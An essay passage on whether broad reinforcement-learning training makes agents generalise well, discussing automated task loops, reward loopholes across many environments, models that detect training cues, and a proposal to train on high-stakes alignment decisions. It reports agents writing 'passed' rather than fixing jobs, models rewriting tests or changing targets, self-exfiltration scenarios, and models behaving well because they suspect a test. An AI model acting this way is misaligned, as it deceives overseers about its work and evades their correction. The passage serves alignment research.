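Dong and colleagues automated a loop of this kind, although with synthetic tasks rather than customers' requests. They tested their agent on new tasks in held-out environments. A second agent read the records of the first agent's failures and identified the environments where it did worst and the skills it lacked. The system then generated tasks aimed at those weaknesses and continued training. On a test of working with databases, their larger model's score rose from 29.5% to 36.3% after one round and 38.1% after two. The loop also improved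 another team's model.

For proxy exploits, the effect of broad training depends on what the developer rewards. If a reviewer checks whether the nightly job runs, feedback can remove the exploit. If the developer rewards a green dashboard or a satisfied customer, training will reinforce writing "passed" directly, especially on jobs that the agent can't repair honestly. Training then directly optimizes an exploit that started as generalization.

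Feedback also arrives late. If customers use an agent a million times a day and the developer updates it once a month, about 30 million uses occur between updates. That delay is tolerable for a wrong status entry that someone can correct, but much worse for an exploit that destroys data or goes unnoticed. Exploits can go unnoticed because an episode with a falsely high score is recorded as a success.

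### Where breadth runs out

An enormous training distribution can still leave out something simple. DeepMind's 3D world allowed more than 10^40 tasks, yet human players solved a few hand-made tests that the agent couldn't. One test required using an object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in the generated tasks.

Developers also leave things fixed unintentionally. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers often keep the same harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs its commands, when they broaden tasks and environments. An agent could train in thousands of environments and see its tools presented in only one way. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), the performance of language agents often collapses when the rules of their environment change, such as which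 actions are available or what those actions do.

Some situations are impossible to stage. A developer can copy a customer's database, but no customers depend on the copy. A developer also can't safely give an agent thousands of real chances to do something irreversible. Simulations can help, as the robot hand showed, but only if the agent treats the simulated situation like the real one.

An agent may instead learn to recognize training. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, demonstrates this in a deliberately artificial case. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to behave like a mixture of several policies, with cues in the prompt affecting which one it used. They then gave it the same questions with two different formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on questions with one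 tag reduced its performance on questions with the other tag to zero, because the training changed which policy the model used without improving the policies themselves.

Adding more tasks doesn't help if they all carry the same cue. If every training project has a folder named "tests", a thousand more projects from the same pipeline will have one too, and training will still never test what the agent does without one.

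#### More environments, more loopholes

Broader training also includes more flawed rewards, which gives agents more chances to earn reward by cheating. If each environment has a 2% chance of containing a usable loophole, ten environments have about an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 1,978 would contain about 40. If the loopholes differ, looking for loopholes is the strategy that works in all of the flawed environments.

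At this scale, people can't check every reward by hand. Dong and colleagues used a language model to write the tasks and the scripts that scored them. They kept a script-checked task only if an agent passed it in at least two of five attempts. This filter removes tasks that are too hard or broken, but it would also keep a task that the agent passed by a trick. One environment can have several loopholes. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, one model rewrote the test, and another changed the target number to match a sum it could already do.

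Training on many environments where only honest work earns reward may partly offset the flawed ones. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 example answers each and varied the share that contained cheating. In later reinforcement learning, models that had seen 5% cheating examples started to cheat later than those that had seen 10% or 20%, and two of the three also ended up cheating less. But this experiment varied the fine-tuning data, and varying the share of flawed environments in reinforcement learning could have a different effect.

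### Broadening alignment training on purpose

If training can't reward good behavior in situations it never samples, one response is to sample more of the situations where behavior matters most. The forum essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training directly on high-stakes decisions rather than hoping that good behavior as a chatbot extends to them. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the system should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the system realizes that it could influence the people around it to run the world in ways most of them would prefer.

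The author, who used to train networks to recognize objects, explains the idea with forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognizing one with four. If it was trained only on forks with three to five tines, it may fail on one with six, even when everything else about the fork is familiar. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is even further from the training examples. The author therefore recommends adding more kinds of decision to training and varying incidental details such as the setting and the length of the conversation. The added examples could be a small share of training, so they might not make it much more expensive.

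This proposal accepts the weak version of the argument and tries to shrink the set of situations it applies to. The author doesn't expect the proposal to solve alignment alone, and warns that it could backfire if it conflicts with the rest of training. For example, if a developer trains a system to seek power in most tasks and then adds examples where it concludes that it would never seek power, a system that reasons well may decide that the examples are wrong about its goals.

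In the comments, one critic said that Anthropic seemed to have tried something like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become more aware of when it was being tested. The author agreed that the attempt seemed to have largely backfired and called this bad news for alignment in general. The author suggested using more examples in more varied forms, so that they would look less like tests. But unusual, high-stakes decisions may look like tests however a developer writes them. A model might then behave well in the examples because it suspects a test, and the reward would reinforce that motive along with the behavior.

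Another commenter doubted that anyone knows which dimensions to broaden. Language models work with very long lists of numbers, and covering even a slightly wider range of each number could take vastly more data. If there were 100 independent dimensions, widening each by 20% would multiply the volume by about 80 million. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in practice. Going from one training repository to eight noticeably helped in new ones, so networks evidently don't need data that fills the whole space. But those results concern skill, and an agent that lacks skill in a new repository fails visibly, so a developer can see which kind of variety helped.

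It is harder to see which kind of variety improves an agent's motives. The author uses honesty training as an example. A model may represent honesty in general separately from honesty when someone can check, and training could mainly strengthen the second. Varied examples would help training distinguish the two only if some rewarded honesty when the model believed nobody could check. The developer would have to create that belief and still be able to score the answer.
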